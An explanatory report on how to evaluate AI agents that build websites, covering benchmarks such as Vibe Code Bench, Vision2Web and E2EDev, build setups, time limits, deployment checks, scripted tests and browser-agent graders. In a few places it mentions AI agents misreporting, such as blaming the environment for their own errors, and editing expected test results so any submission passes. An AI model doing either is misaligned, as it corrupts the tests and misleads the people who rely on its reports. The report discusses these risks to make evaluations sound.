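InteractWeb-Bench requires seashell-colored backgrounds for a site that the user requests only with "Make a recycling game website". No developer would think of that color from the request, and the agent can learn about it only by asking about colors. This is acceptable for testing whether agents ask questions, but Wang and colleagues also intend the minimalist to test whether they choose sensible defaults, and a sensible default earns no credit if it differs from the hidden value.

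Every detail that ICAE-Bench hides can be recovered. To make sure that each complete document is sufficient to build its project, Peng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 build every project from its document, and corrected any faults this revealed in the documents or tests. Claude Opus 4.8 has the highest score on the full benchmark, and may benefit slightly from documents that its own attempts helped to correct.

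The problem is worse in the first round of Asuka-Bench, where the agent can't ask questions. Wang and colleagues instruct the model that writes the vague request to reflect every functional point in the PRD. They also let Claude Sonnet 4.6 continue for eight rounds, after which it had passed every test case. This is good evidence that the test cases are achievable, but it doesn't show that a good developer could have inferred them from the request, because the agent had received seven rounds of feedback by then.

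Their published example, a page that ranks suppliers, contains a requirement of this kind. The request lists five columns: rank, supplier name, and three overall scores. One hidden test case requires users to be able to sort the list by clicking the header of any sub-indicator, such as delivery time. A list with only the requested columns has no such headers, so it would fail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 6 of this project's 16 test cases in the first round, 11 in the second and 14 in the third.

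An evaluator could look for such cases by asking a few developers what they would build from the vague request and what questions they would ask. If a requirement appears in none of their answers, it shouldn't count until the agent has had a chance to learn about it.

### Sensible choices that the tests do not expect

Many good sites could satisfy a vague request, so an agent has to invent some of the details. InteractWeb-Bench measures how often a site contains elements that the original instruction doesn't request, and reports rates from 23.5% to 72.3% of tasks. Wang and colleagues call these elements hallucinations, but a help page in a children's game might be good design. They leave this figure out of the main score, so a useful addition at least doesn't lower it.

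Human annotators checked the grading of 50 Asuka-Bench projects and were told to ignore differences in color, spacing and wording as long as the function worked. The browser agent agreed with them on 93.35% of 3,576 judgments. The annotators also had to follow the literal text of each criterion, so their agreement can't show that the criterion was fair.

*LiveEvalBench* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) takes its functional criteria from the request itself rather than from a hidden document. Language models rewrote real frontend requests in the voices of an end user, a designer, a project manager and a developer. The end user describes a goal in everyday language, while the developer specifies components and edge cases. Two experts chose 100 requests from about 4,000 candidates. In one, a beginner wants a basic page with a gomoku board and visible black and white pieces, and the criteria cover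 little more than that.

The criteria are the same for every site built from a given request, but the evaluating agent adapts the checks to each site. It finds the site's buttons and other elements, then writes clicks and other actions for them, so a site doesn't automatically fail because of an unexpected layout. On 70 projects, the agent's judgments of the interface matched the majority of three human raters 85.7% of the time.

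Adaptive checks give an ambitious page more chances to lose points than a plain one, because a page with more controls can receive more checks, up to five, and a single failed check fails the whole criterion. The main score, on which Claude Opus 4.7 leads with 70.71 out of 90, has no separate component for the features specific to each request. Wang and colleagues break it down by difficulty and type of site, but not by whether the request is in a beginner's or a developer's voice. To find out whether an agent serves a beginner as well as a developer, an evaluator would need to request the same site in both voices and grade the results with the same tests.

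## Setting up the build: tools, services, technology and limits

After choosing the requests, the evaluator has to decide where the agents work, what they may use and when they must stop. These decisions can change a score by tens of percentage points.

### One build in Vibe Code Bench

Suppose an agent has to build an app for reserving parking spaces, with online payment and a confirmation email. The agent starts in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, which the evaluator creates with Docker. The project folder contains little more than a settings file with the addresses and keys of the services the app may use. Isolation gives every agent the same starting point and keeps builds from interfering with each other. Tran and colleagues also let the agent start more containers inside its own, because the finished app has to run in containers and the agent couldn't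 otherwise test what it submits.

The harness is a modified version of OpenHands, which Krishnan picked because it already had most of the tools needed. The agent can run any command in a terminal, edit files, search the web and open its own app in a browser. The models in the original study had the same tools, but GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 had to operate the browser without usable vision, so part of their low scores may come from the setup.

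The agent uses Supabase for the parking spaces, reservations and drivers' accounts. Supabase combines a database, a login service and file storage, and Vals AI runs its own preconfigured copy so that builds and tests use the same infrastructure. The agent still has to design the tables and write the rules on who may read or change each record. This setup is fairly realistic, since many small businesses rent a similar service, but it doesn't test whether an agent can choose and install a database.

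Confirmation emails go to MailHog, a program that accepts mail to any address and displays it on a web page instead of delivering it. Testers can check what the app sent without emailing real people or dealing with spam filters and nonexistent addresses.

Payments go through Stripe's test mode, where a published card number works and no money moves. The prompt forbids simulated payments, so the app must contact Stripe before it shows a driver a success message. Stripe can send delayed payment confirmations to the app's server as messages called webhooks, but the prompt tells agents to skip these and have the app check the payment with Stripe when the driver returns. This makes the task easier and works well on a test machine. On a real site, a driver who pays and then closes the tab too early could be charged without getting a reservation.

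Before submitting, the agent should start the app with Docker Compose, a tool that launches several containers from one file, then click through the app and fix what is broken. The evaluator later starts the submission with the same command. This procedure works the same way for every app and let Vals AI regrade old submissions in November 2026. But the app only has to run locally in a preview mode, so the agent doesn't have to rent a server, set up a domain or keep the site running with many visitors.

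The instructions for this setup are many times longer than the customer's specification. Krishnan's team developed them by running several models on a few specifications and observing where the models failed. No customer would write such instructions, but commercial tools also add their own to a customer's request, and Krishnan drew partly on suggestions from Lovable, which makes one of these tools. The score therefore measures how well a model does with a lot of technical guidance, and the same model might do worse with the specification alone.

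### Limits on time, turns and money

An agent may work on each app for up to five hours. Vals AI originally also had a limit of 1,000 turns, where a turn is one action by the model and the result it gets back. Krishnan had favored counting turns because it treats a model the same whether its provider's servers are fast or slow, and doesn't penalize a model for reasoning at length before it acts. Vals AI settled on time alone because some commercial agents never reveal how many turns they take. Hours also allow a comparison with human developers. (Vals AI still gives both limits on its website.)

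The amount of work in a turn varies, since one agent may change a single line while another writes a whole program. A spending limit would put long reasoning and many short turns on the same scale, but prices change. The team behind Next.js, a web framework, publishes its own tests of coding agents. It calculates costs from current list prices and notes that some models have temporary introductory rates. Under a spending limit, the same model could do less work after its introductory rate ended. Vals AI reports the cost of each build next to the score and doesn't cap it.

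Agents given the same time limit also don't put in equal effort. In Vals AI's results of December 3, 2026, Gemini 4 Neon averaged 24 minutes per app and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 96 minutes, the longest of any model. Because these averages are so far below the five-hour limit, an agent's own decision to stop usually matters more than the limit. Vals AI lists both giving up early and editing until time runs out as common errors.

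In the first version of the benchmark, some agents were still adding features when the five hours ended. They didn't know the end was near and hadn't prepared the app to start, so they scored zero, however good the unfinished code was. Vals AI then added a warning when 30 minutes remain, so the agent can stop adding features and package what works. This seems fair, since a human developer would have a clock.

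An agent can't act on a warning while it is waiting for a command to finish. Krishnan found that GPT-5 could use up its five hours on a command that keeps displaying new log entries and never exits. The published prompt now recommends a version of the command that exits on its own.

Other evaluators set different time limits. Dou and colleagues allowed two hours per site on Vision2Web. On their own Webdev-Bench, where customers' requirements arrive one at a time, they allowed 20 minutes per requirement, or 80 to 100 minutes in total. Time that another model spends checking the work counts toward the limit, so a slow checker leaves the agent less time to build. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* covers a general software benchmark in which agents have up to 20 hours per task.

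### Fixed or free technology

Vibe Code Bench requires React, a library for building interfaces, and Vite, a tool that turns the source code into files for the browser. Tran and colleagues found that apps built with freely chosen technology were too varied to evaluate consistently at scale. The tests only use the finished pages, so the variety probably matters most when starting the apps and connecting them to the supplied services. According to Krishnan, early agents also picked technologies they failed to set up correctly.

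Vision2Web lets the agent choose the technology for full-stack sites. This is closer to an ordinary commission, because most customers don't care what a site is built with, and choosing well is part of a developer's job. The environment still favors some choices. The configuration that He and colleagues print includes client programs for several databases, but only SQLite works without a separate server. An agent that chooses PostgreSQL would first have to install its server.

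If they can choose their own tools, two agents may also build the same site from different parts. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave Codex and Claude Code the same prompts and project files. Their most common choice matched in only 7 of 12 categories, and in six of those seven it was to write their own solution.

VaadinBench suggests how much the choice of framework can matter. It compares Angular, a framework for building frontends in TypeScript, with Vaadin, a framework for building web apps in Java. Each combination of framework and harness had 20 trials.

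| Harness | Success with Angular | Success with Vaadin |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 25% | 80% |
| Claude Code | 60% | 85% |

Codex succeeded 5 times with Angular and 16 times with Vaadin, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Code succeeded 12 times with Angular and 17 times with Vaadin, which could be due to chance. Claude Code led Codex by 35 percentage points with Angular but only 5 with Vaadin, so an evaluator who tested only Vaadin would have found the two agents almost equal.

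However, the company that makes Vaadin ran this comparison and used one small task that may suit its product. The harnesses also ran different models, so the gap between the rows could come from the models. Vision2Web has better evidence on harnesses because it tested the same models on the same tasks in two of them. On full-stack sites, GPT-5 passed 49.7% of the functional test cases in OpenHands and 23.4% in Claude Code.

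A framework's effect is also hard to separate from the effect of the material that comes with it. Jmix, another framework maker, acknowledges this problem in its own comparison, which gave one side a project skeleton and specialized instructions and the other only generic instructions. With three runs per side, it also draws no conclusions from small differences. In the Next.js tests, agents pass more tasks when they have the framework's documentation. A fair comparison would therefore give every framework equally good instructions and preferably come from someone who sells none of the frameworks.

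The better approach depends on who will use the results. A company with existing React applications should require React, because it needs to know how well agents work with it. For customers who will never look at the code, letting agents choose the technology is more informative, provided the evaluator can run whatever the agents submit.

### The deployment check

Vibe Code Bench and Vision2Web have different rules for the deployment check, but both look for the site at a set port, a numbered address on the machine.

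| | Vibe Code Bench | Vision2Web |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent supplies | A Docker Compose file | A start script |
| Port | Set in the supplied settings file | 3000 for full-stack sites |
| Time allowed for starting | 180 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Result if the site fails to start | Every test case fails | Zero for every test case and design image |

He et al. allow up to three iterations to get more sites to analyze, which makes their check more lenient than one that allows a single submission. Dou et al. run the start script in a fresh container, which catches sites that worked during the build only because the agent had installed or started something by hand.

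A score of zero is reasonable for a site that doesn't start, because a customer can't use it, but the score can hide what an agent is good at. In Dou and colleagues' Vision2Web results, only 48.5% of Qwen3.8-27B's interactive frontends started, yet the model passed 45.7% of all functional test cases. Assuming that sites have similar numbers of test cases, the sites that started passed about 94% of theirs. After training, 80.3% of the resulting WebCoder model's sites started, and it passed 67.1% of all test cases, or about 84% on the sites that started. The training seems to have helped mainly by getting more sites to start. The additional sites may have been harder, so the lower pass rate doesn't mean that the model got worse at building features.

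A system can get almost all of its generated websites to start even though many of their functions still fail. *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that generates start scripts by fixed rules instead of asking the model to write them. With each of five models, at least 96.3% of its full-stack sites started. Pan and colleagues also tested a version without the system's central record of how designs, files and interactions belong together. With GPT-5.1, every site started in both versions, but the full system passed 50.8% of the functional test cases and the reduced one only 21.3%.

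### Setup failures and faulty environments

In the original Vibe Code Bench study, 14% of the apps from the five weakest models didn't start at all, while the top models had no such failures. Vals AI describes several typical causes:

- **Installation.** Most models get some installation commands wrong at first. The best correct them on the second or third try, while the worst lose a lot of time.
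- **Networking.** Inside a container, "localhost" means that container, so a server that looks there for a service in another container won't find it.
- **Environment variables.** These are named settings, such as the address of Supabase, that a program receives from outside. Vite writes them into the frontend when it builds the files. If the agent supplies them only when the container starts, the build has already finished without them, and the page may open but be unable to log anyone in.

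The benchmark's prompt may contribute to the last problem. Its sample Docker Compose file passes settings to the frontend in the way that Vals AI calls ineffective on its website. Elsewhere, the prompt includes a method that does work, copying the settings into another settings file, and a warning that real projects may need more than the sample. A careful agent would find the problem by testing, but the evaluator should still correct the sample.

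Other failures come from the environment rather than the agent. Krishnan's team underestimated how hard it would be to run so many containers at once and spent a significant part of its time on infrastructure. While developing the prompt, the team had models build a small test app that made minimal use of every supplied service. Once all the frontier models could build it, the team was confident in the prompt. Evaluators can also use such an app to check the environment, because models can't build it if a service is missing or broken. They should repeat the check after every change.

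It also helps to restart a failed submission, unchanged, in a fresh container. If it works the second time, the cause was probably outside the code, such as a failed package download. The environment is also the likely cause if many models fail at the same time with the same error, while different errors from a single model suggest a problem in its code.

One result in Vision2Web would be worth investigating in this way. In Claude Code, Qwen3-VL-32B got 3% of the static pages to start, while the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B got 46% to start. Vision2Web interprets the low scores as a sign that these models can't do the tasks. But the larger model's output may not have suited the harness, since static pages are about the easiest kind of site to start and the larger model did better on Webdev-Bench, with 50% against 30%. The records of the failed builds could show which explanation is right.

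Agents can also report infrastructure problems. The Vibe Code Bench prompt asks them to list each one with the failed command and error message. It also tells them to assume every error is their own fault, which encourages them to keep trying but may discourage them from reporting. An agent may blame the environment for its own mistake, so these reports can only suggest where to look for problems.

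Next.js discards infrastructure failures and runs the task again. This is fair if the evaluator has defined in advance what counts as an infrastructure failure. Otherwise, the evaluator may be tempted to blame infrastructure when a favored agent fails for unclear reasons, and every rerun gives that agent another chance to pass.

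## Testing with scripts written in advance

A scripted test is usually the cheapest way to grade a running site. The evaluator writes it before any agent has built anything, then runs it on every submission. This works well if the evaluator knows in advance what the page will contain, but is much harder if the agent designs the page itself.

### How a script checks a page

A scripted test finds an element in the DOM, performs an action on it, such as typing or clicking, and compares the result with the expected one. It finds the element using a selector, a short description that should match only that element. The selector may refer to the element's identifier, its position in the DOM or its visible text.

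The following Playwright script tests the FlowTide email field, which must answer "abc" and a valid address with two specific messages:

```js
test("email subscription", async ({ page }) => {
  await page.goto("/");

  await page.locator("#email").fill("abc");
  await page.locator("form > button").click();
  await expect(page.locator("#email + p"))
    .toHaveText("Please enter a valid email address");

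  await page.locator("#email").fill("ana@example.com");
  await page.locator("form > button").click();
  await expect(page.locator("#email + p"))
    .toHaveText("Subscription successful. Please check your confirmation email");
});
```

The selector `#email` matches the element whose ID is "email", and `form > button` matches a button directly inside a form. The message should be in `#email + p`, the paragraph immediately after the field.

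A page may take a moment to show the message, so `expect` keeps checking for up to five seconds by default. With older tools, test writers had to handle more of this waiting themselves. TinyFish's *flaky tests and the prehistory of agent unreliability* describes tests that failed because they clicked a button before it had appeared. Developers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same page.

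Now suppose two agents build these forms:

```html
<!-- Unlabeled form -->
<form>
  <input id="email">
  <p></p>
  <button>Subscribe</button>
</form>

<!-- Labeled form -->
<form>
  <label>Your email <input name="subscriber"></label>
  <div><button>Subscribe</button></div>
  <div></div>
</form>
```

In both forms, JavaScript checks the address and puts the right message in the empty element, with the error in red. Both meet the requirement, but the script passes only the unlabeled one, because of differences in the HTML that a visitor wouldn't notice. In the labeled form, no element has the identifier "email", so the test stops before typing anything, and the evaluator learns nothing about the messages. Correcting that selector wouldn't be enough, because the button is inside another element and the message isn't in a paragraph next to the field.

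The script can also pass a faulty site, since it never checks that the error is red or below the field. To check the position, it would have to compare the coordinates of the error and the field on the displayed page. To check the color, the evaluator would have to decide which shades count as red, since a script that accepts only pure red would fail many well-designed sites.

### Ways to accept more designs

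The evaluator can add identifiers to the requirements. The FlowTide PRD could require the test identifiers "subscribe-email", "subscribe-button" and "subscribe-message" for the field, the button and the message. One script would then work on both forms. According to TinyFish, web developers adopted such identifiers because tests that found elements by style or position broke whenever a designer rearranged the page. But the identifiers also reveal to the agent which components to build, and if the agent misspells an identifier, a working feature fails the test.

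A script can instead look for what a visitor would recognize:

```js
const email = page.getByRole("textbox", { name: "email" });
const button = page.getByRole("button", { name: "Subscribe" });
const error = page.getByText("Please enter a valid email address");
```

A role is the kind of element the browser reports to assistive software such as screen readers, and the name usually comes from the label. These selectors work on the labeled form, however many other elements surround the field, but fail on the unlabeled form because its field has no name. A missing label is an obstacle for blind visitors, but the PRD doesn't require labels.

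Visible text can also be ambiguous. A landing page might have a second "Subscribe" button next to its prices, and Playwright reports an error when a click matches two elements. Text works best as a selector when the requirements specify the exact wording, as the PRD does for the two messages.

Tests can also use an interface meant for programs, such as a fixed server address that receives requests. The coding benchmark *SlopCodeBench* takes this approach in its guide for task writers, *contributing problems*. Task writers specify the commands or addresses and the form of each response, and leave the internal design to the agent. They must also specify anything that could make grading inconsistent, such as the order of tied results.

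A script could use such an interface to try hundreds of email addresses in seconds without opening the page. But the script would pass a site whose "Subscribe" button isn't connected to anything. FlowTide is only a frontend, so the agent would also have to build a server that the customer didn't request.

Finally, the script can accept several layouts. It could look for a field named "email", then for one with that identifier, then for the text field nearest to the "Subscribe" button. Both forms would pass. But the evaluator still has to anticipate the layouts, and each additional rule makes the script more likely to use the wrong element, such as a search box.

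### Agents on Rails

The Agents on Rails benchmark tests how well agents work with Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications in Ruby. The Rails Foundation governs the benchmark and commissioned the software company Evil Martians to build it. *The Agents on Rails Files* (Dementyev and Turner, 2026) describes how the tests changed as the tasks became more open-ended.

Stage 1 has small programming tasks, and Stage 2 has requests for single features. In both, the instructions specify whatever the tests refer to in the code, so Rails' ordinary unit and integration tests are sufficient. Stage 3 has longer stories about developing or maintaining a product. Each step of a story is a new session in which the agent continues from its earlier work. Some of these tasks start without an existing application.

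Nobody can write Rails tests for an interface they have never seen, so for these tasks Evil Martians tests the application only from outside, through a browser or, if the task specifies an API, through web requests. Because these tests don't depend on the code, Dementyev and Turner could also run them on applications written in Rust.

They also want the requests to resemble real ones, which rarely specify every label and button. Two sessions of the same model may then produce different interfaces that are both valid, and the tests have to accept both.

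One technique they recommend for making tests robust is UI mutation testing, in which the evaluator deliberately changes a working interface and checks whether the tests still give the right result. For FlowTide, the changes could look like this:

| Change to a working site | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Rename the field's identifier | Pass |
| Put the button inside another element | Pass |
| Show the message in a different kind of element | Pass |
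| Change the label from "Your email" to "Email address" | Pass |
| Show a different error message | Fail |
| Accept "abc" as a valid address | Fail |

The script that uses `#email` would wrongly fail after any of the first three changes, while the selectors based on roles and names would still work after all four harmless ones. The two harmful changes are necessary because, without them, a test that passes every site would look perfectly robust.

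A later installment of *The Agents on Rails Files* (Dementyev, Petrov and Turner, 2026) explains that an Agents on Rails task consists of an instruction, a test in plain Ruby and two patches, or sets of changes to the code. One patch plants a bug in the application or removes a feature, and the other, the golden patch, solves the task. An evaluator can therefore confirm that the test fails before the golden patch is applied and passes afterward.

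The tests also have to accept solutions other than the golden patch. According to the Rails blog (Ruby on Rails, 2026), the tests check behavior rather than implementation, so an agent's custom fix can pass even if it doesn't follow the usual Rails style.

### E2EDev: prescribed identifiers and executable scenarios

E2EDev is the clearest example of a benchmark that relies on prescribed identifiers. GPT-4o assigned these identifiers in the original projects, and the requirements specify that every agent must include them.

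Liu and colleagues write the tests in the style of behavior-driven development, a method that describes software through examples of its use. Each example, or scenario, states a starting condition, an action and an expected outcome. A scenario for FlowTide might read:

```gherkin
Given the landing page is open
When the visitor enters "abc" in "subscribe-email"
And the visitor clicks "subscribe-button"
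Then "subscribe-message" shows "Please enter a valid email address"
```

A customer can read a scenario and object if it is wrong. To make the scenario executable, a programmer writes Python code for each line, and a tool called Behave runs that code line by line. Each of the 244 requirements in E2EDev has about three scenarios, and each scenario has an average of 61 lines of Python. That makes roughly 43,000 lines of test code for 46 fairly small projects.

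Language model agents wrote most of this material, and people checked it at each stage. After people had approved the requirements, one agent used them and the original source code to draft scenarios. Source code doesn't reveal everything that users might try, so five software testing experts reviewed the scenarios and added unusual cases.

Another agent wrote the Python code. One program checked the code for missing or invalid steps, and a second ran it and reported failures. The agent used these reports to fix nearly all the missing or invalid steps and more than 80% of the logical errors, and people fixed the rest.

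Liu and colleagues compared six ways of using a language model. In the simplest, the model receives the requirements and writes the whole project directly. GPT-Engineer adds a planning step, and the other four methods divide the work among agents with roles such as product manager and programmer. The table shows the results with Claude Haiku 4.5. A requirement counts as met only if all its test cases pass.

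| Method | Requirements met | Test cases passed | Cost per build | Time per build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 48.7% | 63.1% | $0.015 | 53 s |
| GPT-Engineer | 53.8% | 69.4% | $0.016 | 59 s |
| Self-Collaboration | 49.0% | 61.5% | $0.014 | 75 s |
| MapCoder | 49.6% | 65.7% | $0.099 | 129 s |
| ChatDev | 44.7% | 58.1% | $0.174 | 335 s |
| MetaGPT | 5.4% | 10.7% | $0.090 | 366 s |

GPT-Engineer's 53.8% was the best result for any of the six models tested. ChatDev cost more than ten times as much as a direct request and met fewer requirements. These figures are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. The models tested are older or smaller, and the three cheapest methods call the model at most three times per project, whereas an agent may spend an hour trying out the site it built.

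Four experts examined 360 of the projects to find out why builds failed. Every method produced small errors in otherwise correct features, such as mishandled edge cases, missing checks on user input, or incorrect displays. A FlowTide site that accepted "abc" would have this kind of error. Projects built with direct requests or ChatDev omitted the most requirements. In ChatDev, one agent analyzes the requirements, but the agent that writes the code receives only general guidance.

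MetaGPT's very low score may be partly due to the tests themselves. With GPT-4o, it met none of the requirements and passed only 0.17% of the test cases. Liu and colleagues found that its product manager agent kept rewriting or shortening the requirements. If identifiers are lost this way, the scripts can't find a feature even when it works. Similarly, on HumanEval, almost 30% of MetaGPT's outputs with GPT-4o didn't use the required function names.

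However, missing identifiers are unlikely to explain all the failures. The experts attributed 44% of MetaGPT's failures to inconsistent code, including missing files and syntax errors, and another 25% to missing requirements. An evaluator could separate the causes by adding the missing identifiers by hand to some failed sites and rerunning the tests.

The tests in E2EDev check only what a user can perceive in the browser. Liu and colleagues left out detailed backend checks because the backend depends on software and settings that change between environments. A scenario can therefore check that a saved item reappears, but not how the site stored it. They also say the benchmark is small partly because models build different sites from the same requirements, which makes reliable automatic tests expensive. The identifiers solve only part of this problem, since two sites with the same identifiers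 may still need different sequences of clicks.

### I-WebGenBench: a fixed probe for any page

A script can work on an unfamiliar page without prescribed identifiers if it checks something much simpler than a requirement. *I-WebGenBench* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether anything on the page changes when someone uses it.

The benchmark has 201 tasks based on research papers in biology, chemistry, computer science, economics and human-computer interaction. Each task is to build an interactive demonstration of an idea from the paper, such as a chemical reaction with adjustable conditions. People with doctoral-level training wrote the first specifications, and a language model wrote most of the others. After the experts calibrated the model's prompt on their own examples, the model's specifications overlapped with theirs by more than 95%.

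The probe uses Playwright and works the same way on every site. It lists the buttons, sliders and input fields in the DOM, chooses suitable actions for them and carries these out one after another. Meanwhile, a browser function called MutationObserver records changes to the DOM. The benchmark reports how many applications build successfully and how often actions produce a change, which is called the interaction rate. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the five subject areas.

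| Model | Successful builds | Interaction rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.6–100% | 47.8–66.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 97.5–100% | 30.5–51.9% |
| Qwen-3.5 | 93.3–100% | 12.0–19.2% |
| Gemini-3.1 | 78.0–97.1% | 27.9–47.8% |
| Qwen-3-Max | 34.1–79.4% | 37.4–54.5% |

A successful build is therefore poor evidence that a page works. In one example, Kimi-K2.5 produced a polished page with a slider, a toggle and a chart, but none of the controls responded, while a much plainer page by GPT-5.4 worked. The models had to write each application in one response, without tools, so they couldn't test the controls and fix them. The gap between pages that build and pages that work might be much smaller for agents that test their work.

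The reported interaction rate is probably the share of controls that respond, although the published formula defines it as the share of all applications in which at least one action changes the DOM. In biology, only 48.8% of Qwen-3-Max's applications built successfully, but its interaction rate was 54.5%. An application that doesn't build can't respond, so these can't both be shares of all applications. Dai and colleagues also compare the number of responsive controls with the total and give interaction rates for individual pages.

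A change in the DOM is also only a rough sign that a control works. On the FlowTide page, the probe would count a click on "Subscribe" as successful even if the site displayed the wrong message. The probe can also count a working control as broken. If a slider only redraws a chart on a canvas, a single element on which JavaScript paints an image, the visitor sees the chart change but the DOM stays the same.

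The benchmark also uses a model to judge the pages from screenshots taken during the probe, and the two measures sometimes rank models differently. Kimi-K2.5 has a higher interaction rate than Qwen-3.5 in all five subject areas, but the judge gave Qwen-3.5 more points for interaction (16.3 out of 40, compared with 13.9). Either measure could be wrong here.

Layout may also affect the rate. Applications with a sidebar had an average interaction rate of 51.1%, compared with 38.1% for the rest. Dai and colleagues suggest that sidebars help models write better applications, though they acknowledge that other differences could explain the result. Sidebars may also raise the rate the probe measures without making the application better, because clicking a sidebar entry often replaces a whole panel, which changes the DOM even if nothing in the new panel works.

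### Repeatability, cost and freedom

A script's main advantage is that it performs the same actions and applies the same criteria every time. If a score changes between two versions of an agent, the evaluator can rule out a change in the grader's judgment, as long as the tests aren't flaky. A script is also good at exact work, such as entering 281 characters or comparing a total with the sum of 20 items.

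Scripts are expensive to write but cost almost nothing to run, which matters to a team that tests its agent every day. By contrast, Krishnan reports that Vals AI paid $10 to $20 to grade each application with a browser agent in November 2025, or $1,000 to $2,000 per model for 100 applications. Building an application cost an average of $6.66 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $1.53 with GPT-5, so grading an application cost more than building it.

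Vals AI nevertheless abandoned scripts because it wanted realistic requests, and nobody could write unit tests without knowing how an application would organize its code or name its server addresses.

As a compromise, Vals AI also tried describing the desired functions in ordinary language and having a model turn the descriptions into tests after the build. The model could refer to the submitted code and use the identifiers that the agent had chosen. Vals AI tried both unit tests and Playwright scripts, alongside a browser agent that used the finished site. The browser agent alone covered the functions well and agreed closely with human testers, so Vals AI dropped the other two for simplicity. Models have become much better at writing code since then, and a new comparison might favor the generated scripts.

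A model that reads the submitted code could mistake a fault for the intended behavior and write a test that accepts it. The evaluator should therefore set the actions and expected results in advance and let the model choose only the selectors.

The same caution applies to repairing old scripts. Willison, a programmer who writes about coding agents, notes that many developers avoided browser tests because a tiny change to a page could break many of them. He suggests having coding agents maintain the tests. That suits a company with one site that changes gradually, but in a benchmark every submission is a new site, and an agent allowed to edit the expected results can make any submission pass.

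How much a script limits an agent's freedom depends on who is asking for the site. A company that already requires test identifiers on all its pages loses little if a benchmark requires them too, because its agents have to follow that rule anyway. But if a shop owner writes a two-sentence request for a booking page, an agent could fail for omitting identifiers that the owner would never notice.

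## Testing with an agent that uses the browser

A scripted test stops if the email field doesn't have the identifier the test's author expected. A browser agent works much as a person would, looking for anything that resembles an email field and typing into it, so the evaluator can write a test case once, in plain language, and use it on every submission.

### How the loop works

As in a build, a harness connects the model to its tools, in this case a real browser:

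1. The harness gives the model the test case, which specifies what to do and what should happen.
2. It adds an observation of the page, usually a screenshot and some text about the page's structure, such as a list of its buttons and fields.
3. The model chooses an action, such as a click.
4. The harness performs the action, gives the page a moment to react and sends a new observation.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model can return a verdict. The harness keeps the screenshots and other records as evidence.

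In Vision2Web, the agent receives the test case, its earlier thoughts and actions, a screenshot of the whole page, and another of the part in view. The prompt He and colleagues published lets it click, type, scroll, wait, go back, refresh, press a key or answer. It has no action for entering a web address, so it can't get around a broken menu link by going directly to the page.

On a working site, a test of the FlowTide email field might go like this:

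| Turn | What the screenshot shows | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The top of the page, with no email field | Scrolls down |
| 2 | An email field and a "Subscribe" button above the footer | Types "abc" into the field |
| 3 | "abc" in the field | Clicks "Subscribe" |
| 4 | "Please enter a valid email address" in red below the field | Replaces "abc" with "ana@example.com" |
| 5 | The valid address in the field | Clicks "Subscribe" |
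| 6 | "Subscription successful. Please check your confirmation email" where the error was | Reports that every step passed |

Both the labeled and the unlabeled form from the previous section would pass, because the agent doesn't rely on identifiers or HTML structure. It also checks the color and position of the error, which the Playwright script ignored, and can accept any shade that a visitor would call red.

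The evidence is most useful when a step fails. For example, a site might rely on the browser's built-in warning instead of the specified message. The browser draws this warning outside the page, so the screenshot may not include it, in which case the agent would report that nothing happened. The site should still fail the step, but a developer who read only the agent's explanation would look for the wrong fault.

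A browser agent can also repeat a check with different inputs. For one task in Webdev-Bench, the agent built by Dou and colleagues made a page that quotes prices for postcards and folded cards. The grader tried five quantities. Four prices were right, but for 499 postcards the page showed "$344.30.9999999992724" instead of $344.31. A test with only one quantity would probably have missed this.

### From WebGen-Bench to Vibe Code Bench

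*WebGen-Bench* is an early example of this kind of testing, with 647 test cases for 101 site descriptions. According to *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which applications keep changing, the descriptions cover 20 types of site, from company brochures and shops to forums and browser games. For each test case, the agent returns a verdict of yes, partial or no.

If FlowTide's error message had the right words but was gray, "partial" would be a reasonable verdict. But "partial" alone doesn't identify what is missing, and another run of the same test might return "no".

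Tran and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in Vibe Code Bench by asking for a pass or fail on every step. The color of the message would be its own step, and the record would show that only this step failed. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. The evaluator runs the deployment check.
2. For each test case, it opens a fresh browser session with no cookies or logins from earlier tests.
3. A browser agent works through the steps. The steps are fixed in advance, so the agent can't invent its own test plan.
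4. The agent returns a verdict on each step, and a scoring rule turns these into a result for the test case.

The agent runs on Browser Use, a program that lets language models operate a browser. It can take up to 100 actions per test case, which is more than nine per step, since test cases average between 10 and 11 steps. Registering a user might take five actions: three to fill in the username, email and password, one to click the button, and one to check the result. The limit is therefore generous for a site that works, and mainly stops the agent from searching indefinitely for a missing feature.

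### Isolated and chained test cases

Starting each test in a new session makes failures easier to interpret. If deleting a post breaks the page in one test, the next test can still check whether search works.

The isolation is incomplete, however, because a fresh session clears the login but not the site's database. The test cases for an app apparently share a database, since Vals AI had to give each test its own email address to prevent collisions. A fault that damages stored data could therefore affect later tests.

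Vision2Web instead runs several test cases in a single session, each starting from the state the previous one left the site in. Vision2Web calls such a series a workflow, while Tran and colleagues use that word for a single test case. Each test case has an objective, a list of actions and usually some conditions to check. The agent also receives the objectives and actions of the earlier test cases, so it knows how the site reached its current state.

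One of their examples tests the form for writing a post on a discussion forum:

1. Log in and open the form.
2. Enter a title, choose a topic and a subtopic, and check that the form shows them.
3. Submit the post without any content, and check that the site refuses it with an error message.
4. Enter the content, submit again, and check that the new post appears with the right title and content.

The fourth test case doesn't include entering the title again, so if the site clears the whole form after refusing the post, the second submission will fail because the title is missing. Losing text this way would annoy visitors, and isolated tests would probably miss the problem unless someone had written a test for it. But the record would show a failure to create posts, even though posting works when the visitor fills in everything the first time.

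A broken login would do more damage, because the agent couldn't reach the form and all the later test cases would fail. To limit this, He and colleagues put tests of different parts of a site, such as browsing, the shopping cart and the checkout, into separate workflows. They keep tests of the same page together, which avoids repeated logins and navigation.

The two designs respond differently to the same faults:

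| Fault | Isolated test cases | Chained test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Registration doesn't work | Every test that needs an account fails | Every test after registration in that workflow fails |
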